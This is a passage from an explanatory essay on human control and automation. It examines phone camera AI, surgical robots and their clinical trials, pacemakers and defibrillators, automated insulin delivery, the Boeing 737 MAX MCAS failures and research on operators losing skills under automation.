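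The user makes only a few of these choices, but they determine what the picture shows and when it is taken. Most of the phone's choices have an answer that nearly everyone would accept, since few people want a blurred or speckled photograph. The phone still makes mistakes. Shneiderman's example is a camera that focuses on a nearby bush instead of the person standing behind it. A user who knows how can touch the person on the screen to make the camera focus there. This takes a second, and the live image shows whether it has worked. The photographer at the 1997 debate, whose camera focused on a poster behind the speakers, got no such feedback.

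Newer phones have started to help with the user's share of the work too. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes Camera Coach, in which an AI model gives step-by-step suggestions for lighting and composition. The user can ignore the suggestions, so Camera Coach is closer to a photography lesson than to a loss of control, although people who always follow the advice may take similar pictures.

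### Detail the lens never recorded

In March 2023 the Reddit user ibreakphotos tested the impressive moon photographs that some Samsung phones produce. According to Digital Camera World's *Are Samsung phones faking the images they capture of the moon?*, the user blurred a picture of the moon, displayed it on a monitor and photographed the monitor with one of the phones. The phone's picture had detail that the blurred one lacked. That detail was not on the screen, so the phone's software must have added it.

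Samsung has published its own account of how the phones take these pictures:

1. A program trained to recognize the moon, from full to crescent, looks for it in the image. It does not recognize a moon behind clouds.
2. If the user touches the screen or keeps the moon in view for more than 1.5 seconds, the phone steadies the zoomed image. A border on the screen turns from white to yellow.
3. The phone adjusts the brightness, which makes an early-evening sky look darker than it was.
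4. When the user presses the button, the phone takes more than ten frames and merges them.
5. A deep-learning program removes the remaining noise and enhances the moon's details.

Samsung told reporters that the phone does not lay another image over the photograph and that users can switch off the feature, called Scene Optimizer, according to PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023). But HotHardware's *Samsung Denies Its Space Zoom Camera Feature Is Faking Moon Photos* points out that the company did not deny altering the pictures and described how it does so. A program that has learned what the moon looks like can add craters without storing a photograph of them.

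Some reviewers saw little wrong with this. A writer at TechRadar, who tried the Reddit test without success, argued that Samsung had never promised an optical photograph of the moon, and that anyone using 100x digital zoom could tell that some trick was involved. The moon is also an unusually safe subject for such a trick because it always shows nearly the same face to the Earth, so craters learned from other photographs will mostly be in the right place.

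Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in August 2025, applies the idea to subjects that vary much more. Its longest lens magnifies 5x. To reach 100x, the phone enlarges the middle 1/400 of that image 20 times in each direction, so it uses only 120,000 of the sensor's 48 million pixels. Ordinary software fills the gaps by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbors, and the result looks smeared.

The Pixel instead uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI that generates pictures from written descriptions. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* shows a distant deer before and after processing, and says the model runs on the phone and takes a few seconds. According to Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025), the model reconstructs details the sensor can't capture.

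The additions are sometimes wrong. In a later test by Android Authority, a 100x photograph of a passenger jet showed very thin wings and an engine attached to neither of them. PhoneArena describes a user's photograph in which the phone had added text unrelated to anything in the original. Google recommends the feature for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks and does not apply the model to people, presumably because a small error would make a face look like someone else's.

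### Changes the user cannot see

Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel camera at Google, does not think generative zoom is a new kind of process. Phone software has long filled in detail and made errors, and Reynolds said in an interview carried by The Verge Today that generative AI is "just a different algorithm with different artifacts". AppleInsider disagrees, arguing that beyond 30x zoom the phone no longer captures reality. It cites the novelist John Scalzi, who called the results "Pictures, Not Photos."

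Reynolds is right that older software also involves guesswork. Removing noise, for example, requires deciding whether a speck is dirt on a wall or a sensor error. But merging ten frames uses only light that came from the scene, whereas a generative model adds detail based on what similar scenes usually look like. If two different signs were so far away that they produced the same blur on the sensor, the model could not distinguish them, but it could still draw sharp letters on both.

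A Pixel owner who zooms in on a distant sign sets the goal, and can stop the process by zooming less. But they cannot tell which letters the software invented, because those are as sharp as the real ones. If the picture looks good, they may not think to change anything. Samsung's switch has a similar weakness, since people can use it only if they know the feature exists and what it does to their pictures.

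Shneiderman's own rules are stricter here than his praise for phone cameras might suggest. In the February 2020 draft, he quotes a warning from IBM's design guidelines that "imperceptible AI is not ethical AI." Taken literally, this would also rule out invisible noise removal, the kind of hidden adaptation he had accepted in his debate with Maes. A workable version of the rule would depend on what people use the picture for. Someone who wants an attractive deer for a profile photo still gets one if the camera invents some of the fur, but someone reading a license plate after a crash needs to know what was there, and an invented digit defeats that purpose.

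So users of generative zoom control where the camera points and when it takes the picture, but have lost some control over what the picture shows. Designers could give back much of that control by showing the processed and unprocessed versions side by side, as Google did with its deer picture, and by marking the areas where the model added the most. Samsung has instead promised to reduce "potential confusion" between the real moon and a picture of it. That would make the Reddit test harder to repeat, but it wouldn't tell owners any more about their photographs.

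### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument

The da Vinci also changes what its user does, though in a much more regular way. The surgeon sits at a console a few steps from the patient, looking at a magnified three-dimensional image from a camera inside the body. Robot arms hold the camera and the instruments, which enter through small incisions. Each movement goes through several stages:

1. The surgeon moves a pair of hand controllers, and sensors measure their position.
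2. Software filters out tremor. The natural shaking of a hand repeats about ten times a second, while deliberate movements are slower, so the software can remove one and keep the other.
3. The software scales the movement down. At a setting of three to one, moving the hand 30 millimeters moves the tip of the instrument 10 millimeters.
4. Motors move the instrument, keeping it centered on the incision so that it doesn't pull on the patient's skin.
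5. The surgeon sees the tip move and adjusts.

Scaling makes large movements awkward. Moving the tip 60 millimeters at this setting would take 180 millimeters of hand movement, and the surgeon might run out of room. Surgical consoles therefore have a clutch, which disconnects the surgeon's hands from the instruments. The surgeon presses it, moves both hands back to a comfortable position, and releases it to continue.

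The instruments can also bend. A straight instrument passing through a fixed opening can move in only four ways: it can tilt in two directions, turn, and slide in or out. The da Vinci's instruments have joints near the tip, like a small wrist, and *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* (Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão, 2026) counts seven ways they can move.

For most of the robot's history, surgeons could not feel what the instruments touched. Silva-Vaz and colleagues warn that this can lead surgeons to use too much force and cause accidental damage. The latest model, the da Vinci 5, can measure the force at the instrument's tip and pass some of it back to the surgeon's hands. Intuitive announced European clearance for this feature on September 8, 2026, according to Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026).

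This arrangement fits Shneiderman's standard well. The scaling follows the same rule every time, so the surgeon can predict its effect, and the image shows the result almost at once. The software adds no movements of its own. Robots of this kind can also keep detailed records. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a public collection of data from 99 gallbladder operations with another company's robot, the Versius. The data include the position of both hand controllers, the scaling and every use of the clutch. An investigator could use such records to establish whether an injury began with the surgeon's hand movements or a fault in the machine.

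Silva-Vaz and colleagues give malfunction rates of 0.4% to 4.6% for surgical robots. These malfunctions include faulty arms, electrical arcing and pieces of instruments that break off inside the patient. The surgical team can then remove the robot and finish the operation by hand, which overrides the machine completely but takes longer than tapping a screen.

### What trials of robotic surgery found

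Shneiderman wrote in 2020 that surgical robots give surgeons finer control and more precise incisions in places that are hard to reach. Rectal cancer is a good test of this claim. The surgeon has to remove part or all of the rectum together with the fatty tissue around it, working deep in the pelvis and close to nerves that serve the bladder and sexual organs. In the usual alternative, laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon works through similar small incisions but holds long, straight instruments directly. Two large trials assigned patients to one method or the other at random:

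| | ROLARR (2017) | REAL (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 471 | 1,240 randomized, 1,171 analyzed |
| Hospitals | 29 sites in 10 countries | 11 centers in China |
| Surgeons | Varied experience with robots | All past the learning stage |
| Main measure | Switching to open surgery | Cancer returning in or near the same place within three years |
| With the robot | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| With hand-held instruments | 12.2% | 4.0% |
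| Statistically significant? | No | Yes |

The ROLARR trial measured how often surgeons had to switch from small incisions to open surgery. *Essential Updates 2024–2026* says surgeons saw this as the most direct test of whether jointed instruments, tremor filtering and a steady view made a difference in the pelvis. The rate was lower with the robot, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. The odds of switching were 0.61 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.21), according to *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer*. Jayne (2017) concluded that the robot offered no advantage when surgeons with varying experience of it used it.

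The surgeons' uneven experience probably explains part of this disappointing result. *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* reports that every surgeon in the trial performed both kinds of operation. This kept the best surgeons from ending up in one group, but many surgeons had practiced much more with hand-held instruments than with the robot. Silva-Vaz and colleagues cite estimates that surgeons need 15 to 40 robotic operations of this kind to become proficient.

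The REAL trial admitted only surgeons who had already reached that point. The European Society of Coloproctology's *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for recurrence of 0.6% to 2.6% with the robot and 2.4% to 5.6% without it. The difference of 2.4 percentage points means that surgeons would have to use the robot on about 42 patients to prevent one recurrence within three years. At three years, 87.2% of patients treated with the robot were alive and free of cancer, compared with 83.4% of those treated without it. Overall survival was 94.7% with the robot and 93.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

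Patients in the robot group also had better bladder and sexual function at three and six months, and most of this advantage lasted for a year. Less nerve damage during surgery would explain this, so the result supports Shneiderman's claim about precision more directly than the recurrence rates do.

Results outside trials are less clear. *Short-term outcomes in robotic-assisted versus conventional laparoscopic surgery for rectal cancer*, a population-based study of nearly 6,000 patients published in May 2026, found that surgeons switched to open surgery in 9.1% of robotic operations and 16.1% of laparoscopic ones. But surgeons using robots were no more likely to remove the whole tumor with a clear margin, and they less often removed the surrounding tissue in one complete piece. Patients were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

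These studies tested several improvements together, so they don't show how much the scaling or the filtering contributed compared with the three-dimensional view. In both of the methods they compared, the surgeon decides where to cut. REAL is therefore good evidence that automation can improve the work of a skilled person who stays in charge. No robot in the trial worked alone, so it doesn't show whether a surgeon in charge does better than a robot working alone.

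### Robots that operate by themselves

Researchers are now automating some of the choices that the da Vinci leaves to surgeons, including modest ones such as where to point the camera. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information*, a team at Hefei University of Technology (2026) tested a robot arm that holds the camera during surgery on a live pig. The arm moved automatically to keep the surgeon's hand-held instruments in view. To look elsewhere, the surgeon could take hold of a handle and move the camera, much as a photographer can tap the screen to correct autofocus.

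*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger step in July 2025, in which a da Vinci carried out part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. The system consists of two AI models. One processes the camera image and outputs an instruction in ordinary words, such as to grab the duct or correct a faulty movement. The other turns the instruction into instrument movements. According to Electronics360, the models learned from videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons performing the same tasks, with captions describing each task.

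The robot had to clip a duct and an artery and cut between the clips, a procedure that The Robot Report counts as 17 tasks over several minutes. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders, though more slowly than a surgeon. It could still do the procedure when the researchers changed its starting position and added dyes that looked like blood, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*.

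Eight successes out of eight is impressive for a sequence this long, but eight operations are too few to reveal much about rare failures. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Organs on a table also do not bleed or move with the patient's breathing. People still gave what *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* calls "routine help", and the clipping and cutting are only part of the operation.

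In September 2026 a team in Seoul moved to live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing a rabbit's appendix. They trained an AI model on the recordings and had it operate on four other rabbits with two robot arms. The model completed the operation in three of them, taking 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a safety limit on one arm's joints stopped the robot before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later.

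The surgeon kept the important job of pressing a key to tell the model which phase the operation was in, and could take back control at any moment. The four phases were approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. Yee and colleagues had built a program to recognize the phase from the camera image, but during the operations it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In their earlier simulations, replacing the correct phase with the output of such a program reduced the success rate from 81% to 25%. A few keypresses therefore mattered more than most of the movements, which supports the view that control depends on which decisions people keep, not on how many.

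The robot cut with an electric current, and Yee and colleagues added interlocks to this step. The current could flow only if the model's signal was strong enough and came twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and the operator had enabled it. The model applied current for three to five seconds in each animal. The precautions were justified because a surgeon who saw the current start in the wrong place could stop the cut but could not reverse it.

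Removing tumors is harder still because the robot has to judge where the diseased tissue ends. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on kidney tumors, counts only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a three-dimensional tumor-like mass by itself, and in one of them the mass was a piece of rubber. According to the paper, autonomous surgery in general is still largely confined to academic research.

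Newspaper headlines can make autonomous surgery seem closer than it is. In July 2026, researchers in San Diego reported removing the gallbladders of two live pigs with humanoid robots. Curl (2026) covered the work under the headline *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, but the article explains that surgeons controlled the robots remotely. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) states that one senior surgeon worked at the console throughout, with a human assistant beside the animal most of the time. The robots were tele-bots with a human shape. The headline is a small example of the confusion about responsibility that Shneiderman expects from machines that look like people.

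### How much the robots in hospitals decide

In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for surgical robots that resembles the levels for self-driving cars:

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's movements |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control, with some guidance from the robot |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The surgeon starts a particular task and the robot carries it out |
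| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, the surgeon approves it and the robot carries it out |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation without a person |

Audrey Lee and colleagues used a version of this scale in 2024 to classify 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 86% at Level 1 and 6% at Level 3, with none higher. The count is now three years old, but Nordqvist reported in September 2026 that surgeons still control the operation in hospitals. The rabbit operations fit Level 2 best, since the surgeon started each phase.

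The da Vinci is near the bottom of this scale. Yang and colleagues put robots that shrink a surgeon's movements at Level 0, because the instrument still makes the movement the surgeon wants. Yet Shneiderman describes tele-bots as having high levels of both human control and automation. Both descriptions are accurate, because Shneiderman counts the work a machine does, while Yang and colleagues count the decisions it makes. The da Vinci does a lot of work but makes almost no decisions.

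This limits what Shneiderman's two examples can prove. They show that designers can automate how an action happens without taking away the person's choice of action, and REAL suggests that patients benefit when they do. Someone who believes automation reduces control could accept all this and reply that the surgeon gave up no important decision. The phone camera is slightly better evidence, because it makes decisions about focus and exposure. But the photographer can easily check and correct those decisions, and still chooses the subject and the moment.

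It is harder to show that people can stay in control when the machine also chooses the important acts. To test this, researchers would have to let a robot choose where to cut next, then count how often the supervising surgeon noticed a bad choice and stopped it in time. The rectal cancer trials could not measure this because the surgeons chose every cut themselves.

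## Pacemakers and flight control: when should a machine act without asking?

A surgeon using a da Vinci surgical robot chooses every cut, but a pacemaker has to act while its owner is asleep. Shneiderman would limit machines that act on their own to fixed jobs and moments when nobody has time to respond, while Horvitz would weigh the expected benefit of acting each time. Heart devices, insulin pumps and airliners all contain software that acts without asking, and doctors and accident investigators have documented in detail cases where it helped or killed people.

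### How a pacemaker decides

A pacemaker treats a heart that beats too slowly or pauses. A battery-powered unit under the skin connects to the heart through one or more wires called leads, which carry the heart's electrical signals to the unit and the unit's pulses to the heart. With a single lead, the device follows simple rules, which Hayes (2024), in *Pacemaker Timing Cycles*, sets out for doctors:

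1. After every heartbeat, start a timer.
2. If the heart beats by itself before the time runs out, send no pulse and restart the timer.
3. If the time runs out first, send a pulse and restart the timer.

The doctor sets the timer by choosing a lower rate, the slowest heart rate the device will allow. The teaching slide deck *Timing Cycles* gives the conversion: divide 60,000, the number of milliseconds in a minute, by the rate in beats per minute to get the interval in milliseconds. A lower rate of 60 gives an interval of 1,000 milliseconds, and a rate of 50 gives 1,200.

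Suppose the doctor has chosen 60 and the pacemaker has just sent a pulse:

| Time | Event | Next pulse due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The pacemaker sends a pulse | 1,000 ms |
| 800 ms | The heart beats by itself, so the pacemaker withholds its pulse | 1,800 ms |
| 1,800 ms | No beat has come, so the pacemaker sends a pulse | 2,800 ms |

The device checks only whether a beat arrived in time. It ignores any signal for a short period after each beat so it doesn't count the same beat twice.

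A pacemaker with leads in an upper and a lower chamber of the heart can follow the upper chamber's own beats and make the lower chamber beat a moment later. This is risky if the upper chamber starts to race, so an interlock limits the pacing rate without anyone having to watch. In one of Hayes's examples, the device waits 200 milliseconds after an upper beat before it paces the lower chamber, then ignores the upper chamber for another 400 milliseconds, so it can respond at most once every 600 milliseconds, or 100 times a minute. If the upper chamber raced at 150 beats a minute (one every 400 milliseconds), the device would respond to every second beat, and the lower chamber would beat at a safe 75.

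Engineers also had to decide what the device should do when a signal is ambiguous. A pulse in the upper chamber can cause an electrical echo that the lower lead picks up. If the device counted the echo as a heartbeat, it would withhold a pulse from a heart that might not beat without one. So if a signal arrives just after an upper pulse, the pacemaker paces the lower chamber anyway, and does so early, after 110 milliseconds instead of 200 in Hayes's diagram. Pacing early avoids the point in the heartbeat when a pulse could trigger a dangerous rhythm. Engineers chose to pace in ambiguous cases because an unnecessary pulse is usually harmless, while a missing one may not be.

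### Who controls a pacemaker

Patients control almost none of this, which is why Shneiderman's chart puts the pacemaker under low human control. Their doctors have a lot of control, but they exercise it over months, while the device acts within milliseconds. Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007), which the manufacturer released for teaching, describes how a doctor can change the implanted device's settings without further surgery. At routine checkups, staff test the battery and leads and review stored charts of the patient's heart rate. If they change a setting, they check a report that lists every change from that visit.

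Clinics can also follow patients between visits. Boston Scientific's *Reference Guide* to its Accolade and related pacemakers describes a remote monitoring system that gives clinicians the device's data, and a logbook that stores episodes of abnormal rhythm. Every 21 hours, some models test how strong a pulse the upper chamber needs, then set the output to twice that. If a fault keeps recurring, the device falls back to basic pacing.

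The backup mode was dangerous for some patients. In December 2024 Boston Scientific warned doctors that a battery problem could put some Accolade pacemakers into this mode permanently. A pacemaker in this mode has fixed settings and is more likely to mistake signals from nearby muscles for heartbeats, so it could withhold pulses that a patient needed. The company had reports of two deaths. Doctors could not change the settings of a pacemaker stuck in this mode, so they had to replace it.

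### When a defibrillator should fire

An implanted defibrillator can treat a dangerously fast heartbeat with a burst of quick pulses, which often restores a normal rhythm painlessly, or with a shock. According to *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, the device measures each interval between beats and compares it with limits the doctor has programmed. At 200 beats a minute, for example, the interval is 300 milliseconds. The doctor decides how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device acts.

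The device can't ask the patient, who may faint within seconds, so it can only act or wait. Acting too readily can do harm, because many fast rhythms are not immediately dangerous and some dangerous ones stop by themselves. Doctors call it inappropriate therapy when the device treats a rhythm it should have left alone, and an inappropriate shock is painful and frightening. For years they accepted this because, as *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* recounts, they thought quick treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death.

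The cardiologist Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that belief in MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012. They recruited 1,500 patients who were at high risk but had not yet had a dangerous rhythm, randomly assigned them to one of three ways of programming the device, and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

| | Conventional | High rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
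| At 170–199 beats a minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Record only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| At 200–249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| At 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Had inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.7% |

Both new settings greatly reduced inappropriate therapy. With the high-rate setting, patients also died at less than half the rate of those with conventional programming (hazard ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85). The lower death rate with the delayed setting could have been due to chance (0.56, 0.30 to 1.02).

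Appropriate therapy also fell, which suggests that conventional devices had treated many real but slower arrhythmias that would have ended on their own. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) draws this conclusion and adds that the bursts of quick pulses may do harm. It calls the results hypothesis-generating. That caution is reasonable for the findings on deaths, since only 73 patients died in the whole trial.

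The finding on inappropriate therapy is more reliable because other trials support it. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes one of them, ADVANCE III, in which devices waited for either 18 fast intervals out of 24 or 30 out of 40. The longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting. At 200 beats a minute, 18 intervals last 5.4 seconds and 30 last 9 seconds, a difference of 3.6 seconds.

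*AHA*, Stuart's news report on the MADIT-RIT results, quotes the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff's advice that doctors should wait "for certainty of detection before implementing therapy." Wilkoff accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias. Guidelines now take the same approach. For patients like those in MADIT-RIT, a 2015 consensus statement by four heart rhythm societies recommends that devices wait at least 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 intervals, and treat only rhythms faster than a limit of 185 to 200 beats a minute. European guidelines from 2022 give the same waiting time and a limit of at least 188.

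Horvitz's method would have given the wrong answer here before 2012, because doctors overestimated the harm of waiting. A trial that measured the results of acting and waiting helped, because doctors could then change a few settings. A better display or an override would not have helped an unconscious patient. But devices keep their old settings until somebody changes them, and *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* points out that far more patients have older devices than receive a new one each year.

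### Insulin pumps and announced meals

Automated insulin delivery is a middle case, in which the machine gives most doses unasked but still needs information from its user. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and some people with type 2 diabetes also need to take it. Too little insulin damages the body over years, while too much can make someone lose consciousness within hours. An automated system repeats the same steps about every five minutes:

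1. A sensor under the skin estimates the user's glucose (blood sugar) level.
2. A program predicts where the level is heading.
3. A pump gives more insulin, less or none.

The user doesn't approve these doses. At meals, though, most systems rely on the user to say when they are about to eat, usually by entering the amount of carbohydrate. Food can raise glucose within minutes, but insulin from a pump takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. Only the user knows in advance that a meal is coming, and a pump that waited for glucose to rise would deliver the insulin too late.

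In a trial published in 2025, Yogish Kudva and colleagues gave one such system to about two-thirds of 319 adults with type 2 diabetes who took insulin. The rest kept their usual injections or pump, and everyone wore a glucose sensor. Over 13 weeks, the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 48% to 64% with the system and from 51% to 52% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day.

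The announcement can be approximate. In a 2023 trial, Goran Petrovski and colleagues asked 34 adolescents with type 1 diabetes either to count their carbohydrates or to choose among three preset amounts. Those who counted spent 80% of the time in the target range, compared with 74% for those who used the presets. Doctors usually aim for at least 70%.

Some people may not need to announce meals at all. Also in 2023, Aideen Daly and colleagues reported a trial of a fully automatic system in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes. The participants' blood glucose was in range 66% of the time with the system and 32% with their usual treatment. The result may not carry over to type 1, because most people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, which probably helps after meals.

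Announcing a meal and then skipping it is more dangerous than forgetting to announce one. If a user forgets to announce lunch, the pump responds late to the rise in glucose, which stays high for a few hours. If the user announces lunch and then skips it, the pump has already delivered insulin for the meal. It can reduce later doses but can't take back that one. A program that predicts meals should therefore give a full mealtime dose only when a meal is almost certain.

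### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX contained software that acted without asking, on much weaker grounds. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), Boeing added it because of the plane's engines, which are larger than those on the previous 737 and mounted higher and farther forward. When the plane approaches a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots then have to pull harder, as they would in the older plane.

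MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A large angle is a sign of an approaching stall. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a large angle, the following happened:

1. MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down.
2. The pilot pressed a switch on the control column to bring the nose back up.
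3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. MCAS had activated four times during that flight.

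The Lion Air plane had nearly crashed the day before. A mechanic had just replaced the sensor with a refurbished one, which later proved to be wrongly calibrated. MCAS activated on the next flight, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat recognized the problem. He told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn that using them had saved the plane.

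Few pilots could have known that they were fighting MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer farther at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX later told investigators that he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

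Shneiderman writes that Boeing's designers believed MCAS could not fail, so they left it out of the manual. The committee's evidence suggests that Boeing's mistake was instead to expect pilots to deal with any malfunction, even though most did not know MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to such a problem within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The company also wanted to avoid extra costs, certification work and pilot training, and in 2013 its employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system.

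Telling pilots about the problem was not enough to prevent the second crash. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised emergency procedure. Ethiopian investigators found that the crew of flight 302 cut power to the stabilizer but could not move it with the hand-turned wheel. Power later came back on, apparently because the crew restored it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The pilots could not use the override successfully at that speed in the time they had.

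### What the pacemaker had and MCAS lacked

Pacemakers and MCAS both do a fixed job that engineers defined in advance, so that alone can't justify acting without asking. The pacemaker also meets several conditions that MCAS did not meet in 2018:

| Condition | Pacemaker | MCAS in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| A doubtful reading leads to the safer action | Usually, since an extra pulse rarely does harm | No, one bad sensor could push the nose down |
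| The machine's actions stay within a safe limit | Yes, the device has a maximum rate | No, each command added to the last |
| The machine has a fallback after a fault | Yes, basic pacing, though it can fail | No, MCAS continued to act on the bad reading |
| Safety does not depend on a quick rescue | Yes, the patient may be asleep | No, pilots had to react within seconds |
| The people in charge know what it does | Yes, doctors choose the settings | No, the pilots' manual left it out |
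| People can see what it has been doing | Yes, in stored records | No, pilots had no display of its activity |

More sensors would solve only part of the problem. A single-lead pacemaker also depends on one source of information, and it is acceptable because engineers chose the safer response to doubtful signals. A defibrillator's shock can do more harm than a pacemaker's pulse, so it should require stronger evidence. MCAS could do far more harm than either, and its intervention was the least urgent because the plane could fly safely without it.

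Boeing's repairs, which the FAA approved in November 2020, address most of these failures. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it must leave the pilots enough control to hold the plane level. A separate monitor compares the two flight computers and shuts down faulty stabilizer commands. Boeing also repaired the alert that warns pilots when the sensors disagree, which had been broken on more than 80% of MAX planes.

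When two sensors disagree, there is no way to tell from their readings alone which one is wrong, so MCAS stops. A pacemaker can't stop if the patient's heart won't beat by itself. The right response to uncertainty depends on what the machine does, and someone has to work it out for each machine before it goes into use.

The FAA also required, more broadly, that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safety must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Designers therefore could not assume that pilots would always be able to intervene at the last minute, and psychologists had been explaining for decades why pilots often cannot.

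### Taking over after only watching

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens when a machine does most of a job and a person stands by. Designers automate work because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate. The hardest is taking over when something goes wrong. This takes more skill than routine work, but operators lose skills they seldom use. They also need to know what the machine has been doing, but people find it very hard to watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

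Bainbridge concluded that the best automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. An alarm can help people notice a failure, but it doesn't restore their skills or show them how the situation developed. The Lion Air pilots had many alarms at once, which made the problem harder to identify.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, described the general problem in 2017, calling it the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human supervisors are to notice critical information and take over successfully. People reasonably stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Endsley later testified to the House committee that MCAS should have had a display showing when it was on and each time it engaged.

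Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people with more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when machines chose actions as well as analyzing information.

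Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether the lumberjack effect applies to experts doing complex work. They studied licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected tradeoff. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study had used unsuitable automation, measured awareness poorly and perhaps had too few participants to detect the effect. The dispute matters because many of the experiments behind the effect tested students, who lack the training of a pilot or plant operator, on simplified tasks.

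Studies of professionals suggest that some skills last longer than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand mostly well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing when an instrument had failed. So pilots may find it easier to take back control of the aircraft than to work out why they need to.

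Doctors may lose skills in a similar way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the centers introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the study does not prove that using AI caused the drop. But these doctors still steered the instrument themselves, which suggests that skills can fade even when people do more than watch.

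### Are control and automation independent?

Shneiderman cites Bainbridge and Endsley as critics of autonomy, and he acknowledges that fading skills and vigilance are difficult, unsolved problems. He does not discuss how much these problems complicate his own two-axis chart. If more automation makes people worse at taking over, it tends to reduce human control unless the designer prevents it.

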